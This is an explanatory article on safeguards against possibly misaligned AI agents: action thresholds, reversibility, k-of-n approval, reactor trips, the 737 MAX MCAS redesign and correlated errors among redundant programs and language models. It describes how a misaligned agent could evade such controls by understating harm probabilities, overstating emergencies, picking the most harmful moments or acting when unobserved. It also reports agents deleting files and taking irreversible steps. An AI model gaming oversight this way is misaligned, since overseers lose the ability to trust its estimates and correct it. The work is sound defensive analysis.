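# Conservative action thresholds and reversibility as safeguards against misaligned AI systems

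## When should a system that may be misaligned be allowed to act?

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that does tasks by using tools to edit files, send messages, place orders or run code. Nobody can yet ensure that such a program pursues the goals its developers intended. One safeguard is to restrict when it may act. Developers can let it act only when the estimated probability of harm is very low, require several independent systems or people to agree first, or steer it towards actions that can be undone. This last approach assumes that mistakes will happen. Reactor engineers, physicians and economists worked on versions of these ideas well before AI researchers did.

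Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up its shared drive. Nearly everything there is junk, such as duplicate photos, old logs, and early drafts, but a folder named "old" holds the only signed copy of a contract. The agent can delete the folder, archive it, ask someone, or leave it alone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives almost the same example, in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes every file. OpenAI lists this under "misaligned goals", which also covers misread instructions and instructions planted by a third party. It lists execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out, separately. A misaligned system, then, is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A lost file is not always evidence of misalignment. Willison (2026) quotes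 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, according to Sottiaux, the model had tried to point the setting for the user's home folder at a temporary directory and deleted the home folder by mistake. Nothing in that account suggests a wrong goal. The difference may not matter to the company that lost its contract, but it matters a good deal for which safeguards work.

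### Two ways to be wrong

If the agent deletes the contract when it should have held back, that is a wrongful action. If it refuses to touch the logs and the server fills up overnight, its failure to act is a missed action. When the agent abstains, it declines to act and leaves the default action in force. The default action is whatever happens when permission isn't given, such as stopping, refusing or asking a person. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can read files freely but by default must ask a human before it changes any code or system.

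Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic hopes its models will have, that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe from the company's point of view. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same view into its benchmark scoring. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is fine to carry out and the other includes a single reason to hold back, such as two records that contradict each other. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

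Models also differ in whether they err towards acting or holding back. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models with the majority view of three human annotators on when an agent should go ahead. Depending on the model, it acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where they would have acted. The annotators were all computer-science students, so their majority view is weak evidence of what users want, but the rate of wrongly acting still varied far more between models than the rate of wrongly holding back.

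### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an action does harm. A harmless action brings a benefit B, and a harmful one costs a loss L. Waiting costs D, the loss suffered because nobody acted in time. The expected value of acting is (1 − p)B − pL, and the value of waiting is −D. Acting is better when

(1 − p)B − pL > −D,

which rearranges to

**p < (B + D) / (B + L).**

The right-hand side is the action threshold: the highest estimated probability of harm at which the system may still act.

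In the shared drive example, clearing out a folder is worth 1, the harm from losing the contract is 999, and nothing is urgent, so D = 0 and the threshold is 1/1000, or 0.001. If the disk is about to fill and take the order system down with it, and D, the harm from waiting, is 99, the threshold rises to 100/1000, or 0.1. The agent may then run a hundred times the risk, even though the folder and the contract are the same as before. A crisis raises D, and once D reaches L the threshold reaches 1, so acting is never worse than waiting. D can also fall below zero, because waiting sometimes brings useful information (economists call this benefit option value).

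Medicine has had a rule of this form for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two cut-off points for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests in between. An agent's counterpart to testing is asking a person. Suppose the person reliably approves good actions and blocks bad ones, and each question reduces the payoff by c. Asking then keeps the benefit and avoids the loss, so the agent should act without asking only when the expected loss from acting, pL, is less than c. With L = 999 and c = 1, p must be below about 0.001. If c is only 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.0001, so the agent should ask more often.

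*CATWAY* (2026) applies the three-way choice to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Under its example penalties, a robot given an instruction that is either clear or unsafe should execute it without asking only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule that also accounts for human mistakes: the model should hand over the decision when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. High uncertainty alone does not justify a handover, since the expert may do no better on the same case. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything and stop catching many errors.

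An expected-value rule permits almost any action if D is large enough, so some designers add fixed limits. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent relying on stored memories may act only if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from abstaining, that expected loss is below a fixed limit, and the probability of a serious loss is below a second limit. Neither limit changes, however large the loss from abstaining. The agent will therefore miss some good actions in real emergencies, but nobody can get it to exceed the limits by claiming there is an emergency.

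### What counts as reversible

The other way to raise the threshold is to make the loss smaller. Suppose somebody notices the harm in time with probability q, and undoing it then costs u. The expected loss from a harmful action is no longer L but

**qu + (1 − q)L.**

Suppose the company keeps a backup, so that restoring the contract costs 9 instead of 999, and D is again 0. The threshold now depends on q, the probability that someone notices the loss in time. If someone always does, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the same as with the full disk. If they notice nine times in ten, it is only about 0.009, and if they notice half the time, it is 0.002, barely better than with no backup. A backup that nobody checks until after it has expired is worth nothing. Most of the value of being able to undo an action comes from raising q the last few percent to 1.

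So an action is reversible if someone able to undo its effects can do so in time and without an unacceptable burden. In Pochampally's example, a file in the Trash can be recovered for 30 days but a permanently deleted one cannot, though the user's instruction was the same in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. The third requirement is why deleting a sent message does not unsend it. They distinguish restoration from compensation, which leaves some difference that the owner is willing to accept. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating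 would be prohibitively burdensome. It also notes that an agent's own memory is always easy to roll back, since it is only text; the difficulty is in undoing what the agent has done to the world.

Actions can also become harder to reverse over time. In their file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a document after a second person had edited it. This recovered the saved version exactly but erased the second person's edits. A merge kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but had to leave overlapping edits to be resolved later.

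The order of actions also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Leading models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), this is worse than a single mistake because an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. In the terms above, it raises L for everything that follows.

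OpenAI's instructions to its models fit this arithmetic fairly well. OpenAI instructs them to favour approaches that are easy to reverse, preferably without any work for the user, and to consider a backup or a dry run before an irreversible step. A model asked to delete old promotional emails, for example, should offer to archive them. It is less clear how much models respond to reversibility in practice. In Pochampally's tests, models went ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, but about half of the test pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

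### Asking for agreement

A k-of-n agreement rule permits an action only if at least k of n systems, sensors or people approve it. Suppose three checkers review each deletion the agent proposes. Each lets through 5% of the bad deletions and 95% of the good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve, a bad deletion gets through with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and a good one with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

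The last column below connects this to the threshold by giving the share of bad deletions among those that get through, assuming that one proposed deletion in ten is bad.

| Rule | Bad actions let through | Good actions let through | Bad share of what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 95% | 0.58% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 99.3% | 0.08% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 86% | 0.0016% |

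With the threshold at 0.001, a single checker is not good enough. Requiring approval from two out of three checkers just meets the threshold, and blocks fewer good deletions than the single checker did. Requiring all three to approve clears it by a factor of about sixty but blocks one good deletion in seven. Whether that is acceptable depends on D. Blocking a good action hardly matters for a shared drive at a quiet time, but it obviously would for a braking system.

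All of this multiplication assumes independence, which is a strong assumption for language models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models predicted whether coding attempts would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those agreements.

### What misalignment adds

The arithmetic so far assumes that harmful errors occur at random, but a misaligned system may pick its occasions. Suppose a system makes a thousand deletions, of which 990 would each do 10 units of harm if they went wrong and ten would each do 10,000. If one deletion goes wrong at random, the expected harm is about 110 units. If the system picks one of the most harmful deletions, the harm is 10,000. The error rate is one in a thousand in both cases, so a long clean record is little evidence about whether the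 system would choose a highly harmful action. A misaligned system may also affect q, because if it can tell when nobody is watching, it can act then, and the chance that anyone notices in time drops towards zero.

Someone also has to estimate the numbers in the inequality. An agent that supplies its own estimate of p can pass any threshold by reporting a low one. It could also overstate the emergency (D) or the ease of recovery (q and u). Even without bad intent, these estimates are poor. Kaddour and colleagues had models review patches that the same underlying model had written for 100 programming tasks. Patches that worked 22% of the time got an average predicted success of 77%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the overconfidence by up to 15 points. That instruction helps with honest error, but it would do less about a system whose goals gave it a reason to get the patch approved.

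A model may not act on its own judgment about when to consult the user. Every model Pochampally tested chose to consult the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Three models were also given an explicit rule for when to consult, and they followed it almost perfectly. This supports writing the threshold down instead of leaving it to the agent's judgment.

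Askell and Carlsmith also start from the concern that training is imperfect, so a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. They therefore want it not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. If it departs from what its users want, they want it to choose the most cautious option available, such as raising a concern or declining. This is a reasonable disposition to train for, but it cannot be the only safeguard because it depends on the same imperfect training.

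A system that may be misaligned should not control the information used to decide whether it can act. Someone else should estimate the risk, ideally from records the agent cannot edit. The checkers should not be copies of the agent, because copies with the same wrong goal don't provide independent checks. Claims about reversibility also need checking. Waghmare and Sufi compared the safety labels that tools carry with their own draft ratings and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of them, the tools' labels would have allowed calls that the draft ratings sent to a human. The draft ratings are also shaky, since a reviewer, who was one of the two authors and worked largely from AI suggestions, agreed with them only about half the time. The default in their design is sounder, because it puts an unfamiliar tool with no trusted label in the most restrictive class until someone shows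 that it deserves a milder one.

The default also needs protecting because an agent can change it by starting work. Once the flight is cancelled, stopping leaves the traveller stranded, so D rises, and so does the highest risk that satisfies the inequality. Askell and Carlsmith compare the good case to a surgeon who declines an operation beforehand instead of walking out halfway through. The check on a suspect system therefore has to come before the first irreversible step.

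## Reactor shutdown and the Boeing 737 MAX: does acting or stopping need agreement?

The agent on the shared drive does nothing until someone approves a deletion. A nuclear reactor keeps running by default, and its protection system determines when to stop it. That system also uses a k-of-n rule, but it requires agreement to shut the reactor down.

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes the system in plants designed by Combustion Engineering. Four channels, each with its own sensor, measure each safety-related quantity, such as coolant flow or steam generator pressure. A channel signals for a shutdown, or trip, when its reading reaches a set limit. If any two of the four signal, breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Both signals must concern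 the same quantity, so if one channel registers high pressure in the containment building and another registers low pressure in a steam generator, the reactor keeps running until a further channel confirms one of the readings.

A channel needs power to report a safe reading, so a channel that loses power counts as a signal to stop. One more signal from the other three then shuts down the reactor. If the whole system loses power, the reactor also shuts down. In other words, the reactor may run only while at least three of the four channels report safe readings. In general, needing k signals out of n to stop is the same as needing n − k + 1 to continue. A designer who requires agreement to stop therefore also has to specify how many must agree and whether a missing answer counts towards stopping or continuing.

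Operators must raise the limit on reactor power by hand, but it falls automatically when power does. The limit sits about 10 percentage points above the current power level. As operators increase power, an alarm sounds, and they must press a button to move the limit up another step, to a maximum of 106.5% of full power. These plants also use separate sensors for protection and everyday control, so a fault in the control system cannot corrupt the readings used to shut down the reactor.

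### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of staying silent when the reactor needs to shut down, and a 0.01 chance of signalling when it doesn't. These rates are only for illustration, and the sums assume that channels fail independently. Under the 2-of-4 rule, a needed shutdown fails only if at least three channels stay silent:

4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

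An unneeded (or spurious) shutdown happens if at least two channels signal falsely:

6(0.01)²(0.99)² + 4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

The 6 is the number of possible pairs among four channels, and the plants have a separate relay circuit for each pair. The same method gives the figures for other rules.

| Signals needed to shut down | Needed shutdown fails | Spurious shutdown |
|---|---|---|
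| 1 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 of 2, taken twice | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes an arrangement called "one out of two taken twice." It also uses four sensors, but groups them into two pairs and needs a signal from each pair to shut down the reactor. It misses more emergencies than 2-of-4 because two failures in the same pair are enough to block a shutdown.

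The 1-of-2 rule rarely misses an emergency but shuts down a healthy reactor about one time in fifty. The 2-of-4 rule improves on both, with about 25 times fewer missed shutdowns and 34 times fewer spurious ones. Compared with 2-of-2, it causes about six times as many spurious shutdowns but about 5,000 times fewer missed ones, which is a very good trade. The two spare channels let the designer require a second signal without needing every channel to work.

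Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-4 removes about 0.02 missed shutdowns per emergency and adds about 0.0005 spurious ones per healthy occasion. If healthy occasions outnumber emergencies by a thousand to one, the move is worthwhile if a missed shutdown costs more than about 25 times as much as a spurious one. A 1,000-megawatt plant that stays off for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, or about $1 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. A core melt would cost far more than 25 times that. However, besides losing revenue, a spurious shutdown trips the turbine and puts the plant through a sudden change, after which the cooling systems have to work.

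Much of the case for a fourth channel comes from maintenance. According to the NRC manual, a 1-of-2 system has only one working sensor while technicians test the other. In a 2-of-3 system, they put the tested channel into its tripped state, so a single false signal from either of the others shuts the reactor down. With four channels, they can bypass one and still have a 2-of-3 rule. The plant keeps only one bypass key for each type of trip, so nobody can bypass two channels at once.

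More sensors do not help if the fault is in the equipment that acts on their signal. The manual cites a risk study of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which attributed 33% of the estimated core-melt frequency to emergencies in which the reactor fails to shut down. In the main sequence, the sensors give a valid signal but the breakers fail to open. The plant has since added another shutdown system that cuts the rods' power at a different point.

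### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), they made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, so that pilots had to pull harder. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

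Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, found that false data from a single sensor had set off MCAS in both cases. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair had left the sensor out of calibration. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and the reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, said that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor vane, and that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this.

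The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that when a vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and the reading goes high. A broken vane therefore triggered the action on the MAX, whereas a reactor channel that loses power counts towards the safe state.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. A full command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software, and five seconds later it issued another command if the reading was still high. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position. If the pilots reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees from its original position after five rounds. The FAA found that after several commands the crews could no longer hold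 the nose up with the control column alone.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a single sensor was acceptable because Boeing's analysis had classed an MCAS failure as not "hazardous". EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), from the European regulator, blames weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment, including undocumented or untested assumptions about how crews would react. In terms of the inequality, Boeing had set L far too low and therefore relied on one sensor.

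The harm was also reversible in principle. Two switches between the pilots' seats cut power to the stabiliser motor, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight used them and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could do the same. After the first crash it ordered a revised emergency procedure, and four months later the second aircraft crashed. EASA found that several simultaneous alerts had overloaded the crews and made the cause hard to identify. The probability q that someone would notice and correct the fault in time was much lower than one would expect from the switches alone. The FAA later required a design in which safe flight did not depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure.

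### What the redesign changed

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the new software turns off MCAS and the speed trim system it belongs to for the rest of the flight, and lights a warning. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to be wide enough to allow for mechanical tolerances and uneven airflow around the nose, but narrow enough to stop false readings from setting off MCAS. When the sensors differ by less than that, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, so a single sensor that swings rapidly up and down has little effect.

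This is close to a 2-of-2 rule for acting. With the illustrative rates used for the reactor, the chance of a false activation falls from 0.01 with one sensor to 0.0001 with two, while the chance of missing a needed activation rises from 0.01 to 0.0199. That miss rate, about one in fifty, would be unacceptable for a reactor's shutdown system but is acceptable here because a missed activation does little harm.

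MCAS skips the comparison and keeps running on one sensor if the aircraft's electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The British Airline Pilots' Association and Turkey's aviation authority were among those who objected to parts of this arrangement. The FAA replied that an undetected fault in the remaining sensor on the same flight was extremely improbable, and that pilots could control the aircraft even if it happened.

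That reply depends on limits that restrict what MCAS can do when its information is wrong, without any action by the crew. MCAS can now activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and it can move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees in total during that period. Using the trim switches pauses MCAS but does not reset it. To limit the effect of repeated activations, the software compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and turns MCAS off before the difference grows too large for the pilots to fly level using the control column alone.

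Comparing sensors lowers p, while limiting the size and number of commands lowers L. The limits still work when the estimate of p is wrong. For instance, a flock of birds could hit both vanes on the nose and cause matching false readings (a common-cause failure). The comparison would miss the error, but MCAS would activate only once, and in the FAA's tests pilots could control the airplane after a single activation.

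### Which sensor is wrong?

Turning MCAS off does have drawbacks. Pilots who approach a stall or pull hard in a steep turn no longer feel the extra weight in the control column that should discourage them from pulling further. They also lose speed trim, which adjusts the stabiliser as airspeed changes in manual flight. EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the stability rules, but remains stable and can land safely without it.

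Suppose the left sensor reads 4 degrees and the right one reads 20. At least one must be wrong, but the software cannot tell which from the 16-degree gap alone. If a third sensor read 5, the right one would probably be the faulty one, and the software could keep using the other two. For this reason, relatives of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, the British pilots' association and others asked the FAA to require a third source of data. The FAA declined because the aircraft can fly safely with MCAS off, and so the software does not need to identify the faulty sensor.

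This answer works well for MCAS but less well for the pilots, because angle-of-attack readings also affect the airspeed and altitude on their displays. EASA found in simulator tests that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do, and it got Boeing to agree to a further improvement. FlightGlobal reports that EASA accepted that a third sensor was not formally required, but acknowledged that the two-sensor design might lose some of the speed trim system's functions.

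Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the resulting system, which identifies a faulty vane without adding another vane. Five software monitors compare each vane's behaviour with what physics predicts. A healthy vane swings briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts its nose at take-off, then settles near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane that a bird has hit may jump to a very high value and lose the current to its anti-ice heater. If a vane behaves wrongly, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and tells the pilots whether the left or right vane has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but it tests the monitors on known failures, and Boeing gives no figure for how often they would reject a healthy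 vane. Boeing also added a switch to silence the stall warning, in case a bad reading gets past the monitors.

The FAA certified the first model with this system, the 737-10, in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). By law, newly built MAX aircraft must have the system or an equivalent from one year after that date, and the whole MAX fleet must have one from three years after it (summarised in Federal Register, 2025).

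### Finding the safe state first

On the MAX, two sensors must agree before MCAS acts, whereas in the reactor two channels must agree before the plant shuts down. The designs are consistent because each favors its system's safe state. A reactor with its control rods in is safer than one running outside its limits, so its rule must make a missed shutdown unlikely. The MAX rule must instead guard against false activation, because the aircraft is nearly as safe without MCAS as with it.

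Under the FAA's test, a system must still work after any single failure if continued safe flight depends on it, but it may switch off if the aircraft can fly safely without it. Engineers call the first kind of design fail-operational and the second fail-safe, and the test applies well beyond aircraft. MCAS is now mostly fail-safe. A twin-engined airliner's propulsion has to be fail-operational, because the aircraft must be able to fly and land on one engine.

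The right choice can change during a single flight, because switching off automation is safe at cruising height but may be dangerous just above a runway in fog. In the redesigned MAX, each flight control computer normally checks the other's stabiliser commands and can block them. According to the FAA review, this check does not apply to automatic landings on aircraft equipped to continue them after a failure. The autopilot also now disconnects shortly after a stall warning, with exemptions for two-computer operation near the ground, partly because pilots need the autopilot in poor visibility.

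A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three cores later melted because the plant lost its cooling. A fail-safe shutdown therefore depends on fail-operational cooling, which keeps working after a fault. The NRC manual describes a US requirement for equipment, independent of the normal trip system, that starts the backup water supply if a shutdown fails. An aircraft has no equivalent of dropping the control rods, because it has to keep flying until it lands. Some road vehicles also have nowhere safe to stop.

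An AI agent's designer should likewise decide whether acting or stopping needs agreement before choosing k and n. Leaving the contract folder alone is safe, so a deletion should need agreement and any one checker should be able to block it. But stopping halfway through moving the order database to a new server may leave neither copy usable, so if one checker were enough to halt the move, a false alarm could cause an outage. The designer can often create a safe state by keeping the old database running until someone has verified the new one.

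The limits on MCAS could also apply to AI agents. An agent might be allowed to delete 20 files per request, counted from the start of the job so that restoring one file does not let the agent delete another. A numerical limit is weaker against a misaligned system, which could choose the 20 most valuable files. Boeing's last limit is a better model because it depends on how much control the pilots have left. An equivalent limit would stop the agent before it deleted anything the company could no longer restore.

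## Do independently built systems fail independently? From the Knight–Leveson experiment to language models

The failure rates calculated for the reactor assume that its four channels fail independently. This assumption is reasonable for sensors that wear out at different times, but wrong when components share a flaw or receive the same difficult input. Engineers call the resulting failures common-cause failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The problem is worse for software than for hardware, because a bug in one copy of a program is in every copy.

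Running several different programs might avoid this. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978, N teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on two-version systems. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems could fall back on a safe state after a disagreement, but they couldn't detect an error if both programs made the same mistake.

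If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, they fail together on one in a million. Based on such figures, some advocates argued that each version needed less testing. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### A million tests on 27 programs

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program simulated the part of an anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

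Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, the last of which was the launch decision. A discrepancy in any of the 241 counted as a failure.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of 0.0007. There are 351 possible pairs among 27 programs, so independent failures at that rate would put the share of inputs on which two or more programs fail at no more than about

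351 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.00017,

or 170 inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. In the formal test, the count was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts. A figure of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Voting still cut the average failure rate to 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, however, the rate would have been at most 0.0000015, so assuming independence would have underestimated it by a factor of about 27.

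### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the Knight–Leveson experiment had not used the method properly. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with required differences between versions, controls on communication and rules to keep the teams apart. The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Its developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

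Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had used only 1,000 inputs and published no failure rates. David Eckhardt of NASA then led a larger experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow statistical question.

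Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection more relevant to safeguards. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when its versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, no majority forms and the system can decline to answer. Knight and Leveson counted declining as a failure too, because a program that produces no output has not done its job. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe default action. A railway signal can turn red and delay the trains, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep issuing commands.

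Whether two wrong versions give the same answer also depends on how many outputs are possible. A program that decides only whether to launch has one possible wrong answer for each input, so two versions that are wrong on the same input always agree. The same is true of AI reviewers that can only approve or block an action.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and what is hard for one team tends to be hard for the next. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of one program. Two programs written separately fail together at the rate

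E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, teams that never communicate will still fail together more often than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

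Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on its own random 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent across all inputs. Three fail together on 0.01%, compared with 0.0001%. A two-out-of-three vote fails on 0.28% of inputs, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6, compared with 34 under independence.

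The correlation between two programs' failures in this example is only about 0.09. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why such a small number does so much damage. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is roughly p² + ρp. When ρ is larger than p, most joint failures come from the correlation. The more reliable the individual systems are, the less correlation it takes to make p², the estimate that assumes independence, much too low.

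Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that teams can do better if they deliberately use different methods. If some inputs are hard for method A and others are hard for method B, the covariance between the two difficulty patterns, which can be negative, replaces the variance in the formula. In the example, if the tenth of inputs that is hard for A doesn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for B, the two programs never fail together. Even in unfavourable cases, an A–B pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This is a good reason to mix methods, but a designer can't tell how large the benefit will be because nobody knows the covariance in advance.

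Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately built versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. A common target for flight-critical software is one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of running time.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

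Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming, but Shape of Code notes that language models have largely removed it. A developer can now cheaply have five models write the same program or review an agent's next action. Whether five models are better than one depends on how often they are wrong on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs on the smaller leaderboard agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they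 came from different companies.

Part of this agreement arises because people who write exam questions choose tempting wrong options, so models with nothing in common might still pick the same one. Voting doesn't protect against an input that misleads every voter, which is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. Faulty answer keys, by contrast, can make correct answers look like shared errors. If the key is wrong, two models that are both right are marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often to the most accurate models. Some of the extra agreement among strong models may therefore not be error.

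A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors don't fully explain this gap, because the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as the strongest model's.

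Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation directly. It was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. The first figure helps to explain why copies add so little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. On a set of grade-school maths problems, one copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time, but a vote among them captured almost none of the difference. They also give a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

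N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.47, four models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than about 2.1.

This changes the calculations for the three checkers that review an agent's deletions. The table keeps the earlier error rates and share of bad deletions, and adds columns for checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.47. The new columns use Liu's model, in which each case's difficulty is drawn from a beta distribution with a spread that gives this correlation.

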